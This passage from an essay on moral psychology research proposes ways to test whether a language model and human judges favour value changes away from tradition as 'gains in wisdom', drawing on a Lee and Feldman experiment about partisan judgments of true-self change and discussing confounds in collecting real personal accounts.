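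Before anyone votes on the accounts, researchers could give a language model the old and new values from each one in random order and ask which direction of change would be a gain in wisdom. Suppose that half of 100 people had moved towards tradition and half away from it, but the model chose the move away in 80 cases. The model would then favour moves away from tradition much more often than people had made them. To see whether voters share this preference, researchers would ask other people to judge the accounts, then compare their judgments of moves in each direction, using accounts that explain equally well what the old value had missed.

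The woman who wrote about maturing in her faith and turning against abortion is an obvious case to test. A voter who opposes her view of abortion could still find that she had noticed something she used to overlook, but one who treats obedience to scripture as immature would probably answer no regardless of what she had noticed.

Politics could produce the same pattern without a ladder. In their second experiment, Lee and Feldman found that liberals were more likely than conservatives to see liberal changes as the emergence of someone's true self, and conservatives were more likely to see conservative changes that way. The liberal and conservative changes concerned different topics, such as global warming and patriotism, so this wasn't a reversal test. But it suggests that researchers should check how each side judges changes towards the other's values. If liberals reject moves towards tradition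 and conservatives reject moves away from it, both may just be defending their own views. If even conservatives rate moves away from tradition more highly than moves towards it, a shared ladder is more plausible.

Real accounts are harder to compare than invented ones. A student who joins a church at twenty and a widower who leaves one at sixty differ in age and circumstances as well as in the direction of their change. People also explain their past in ways that suit the person they have become, and those who regret a change may not volunteer to describe it. Some will tell their stories much better than others. If researchers had a language model edit the accounts to the same length and style, the model could reintroduce the slant they had collected real accounts to avoid.
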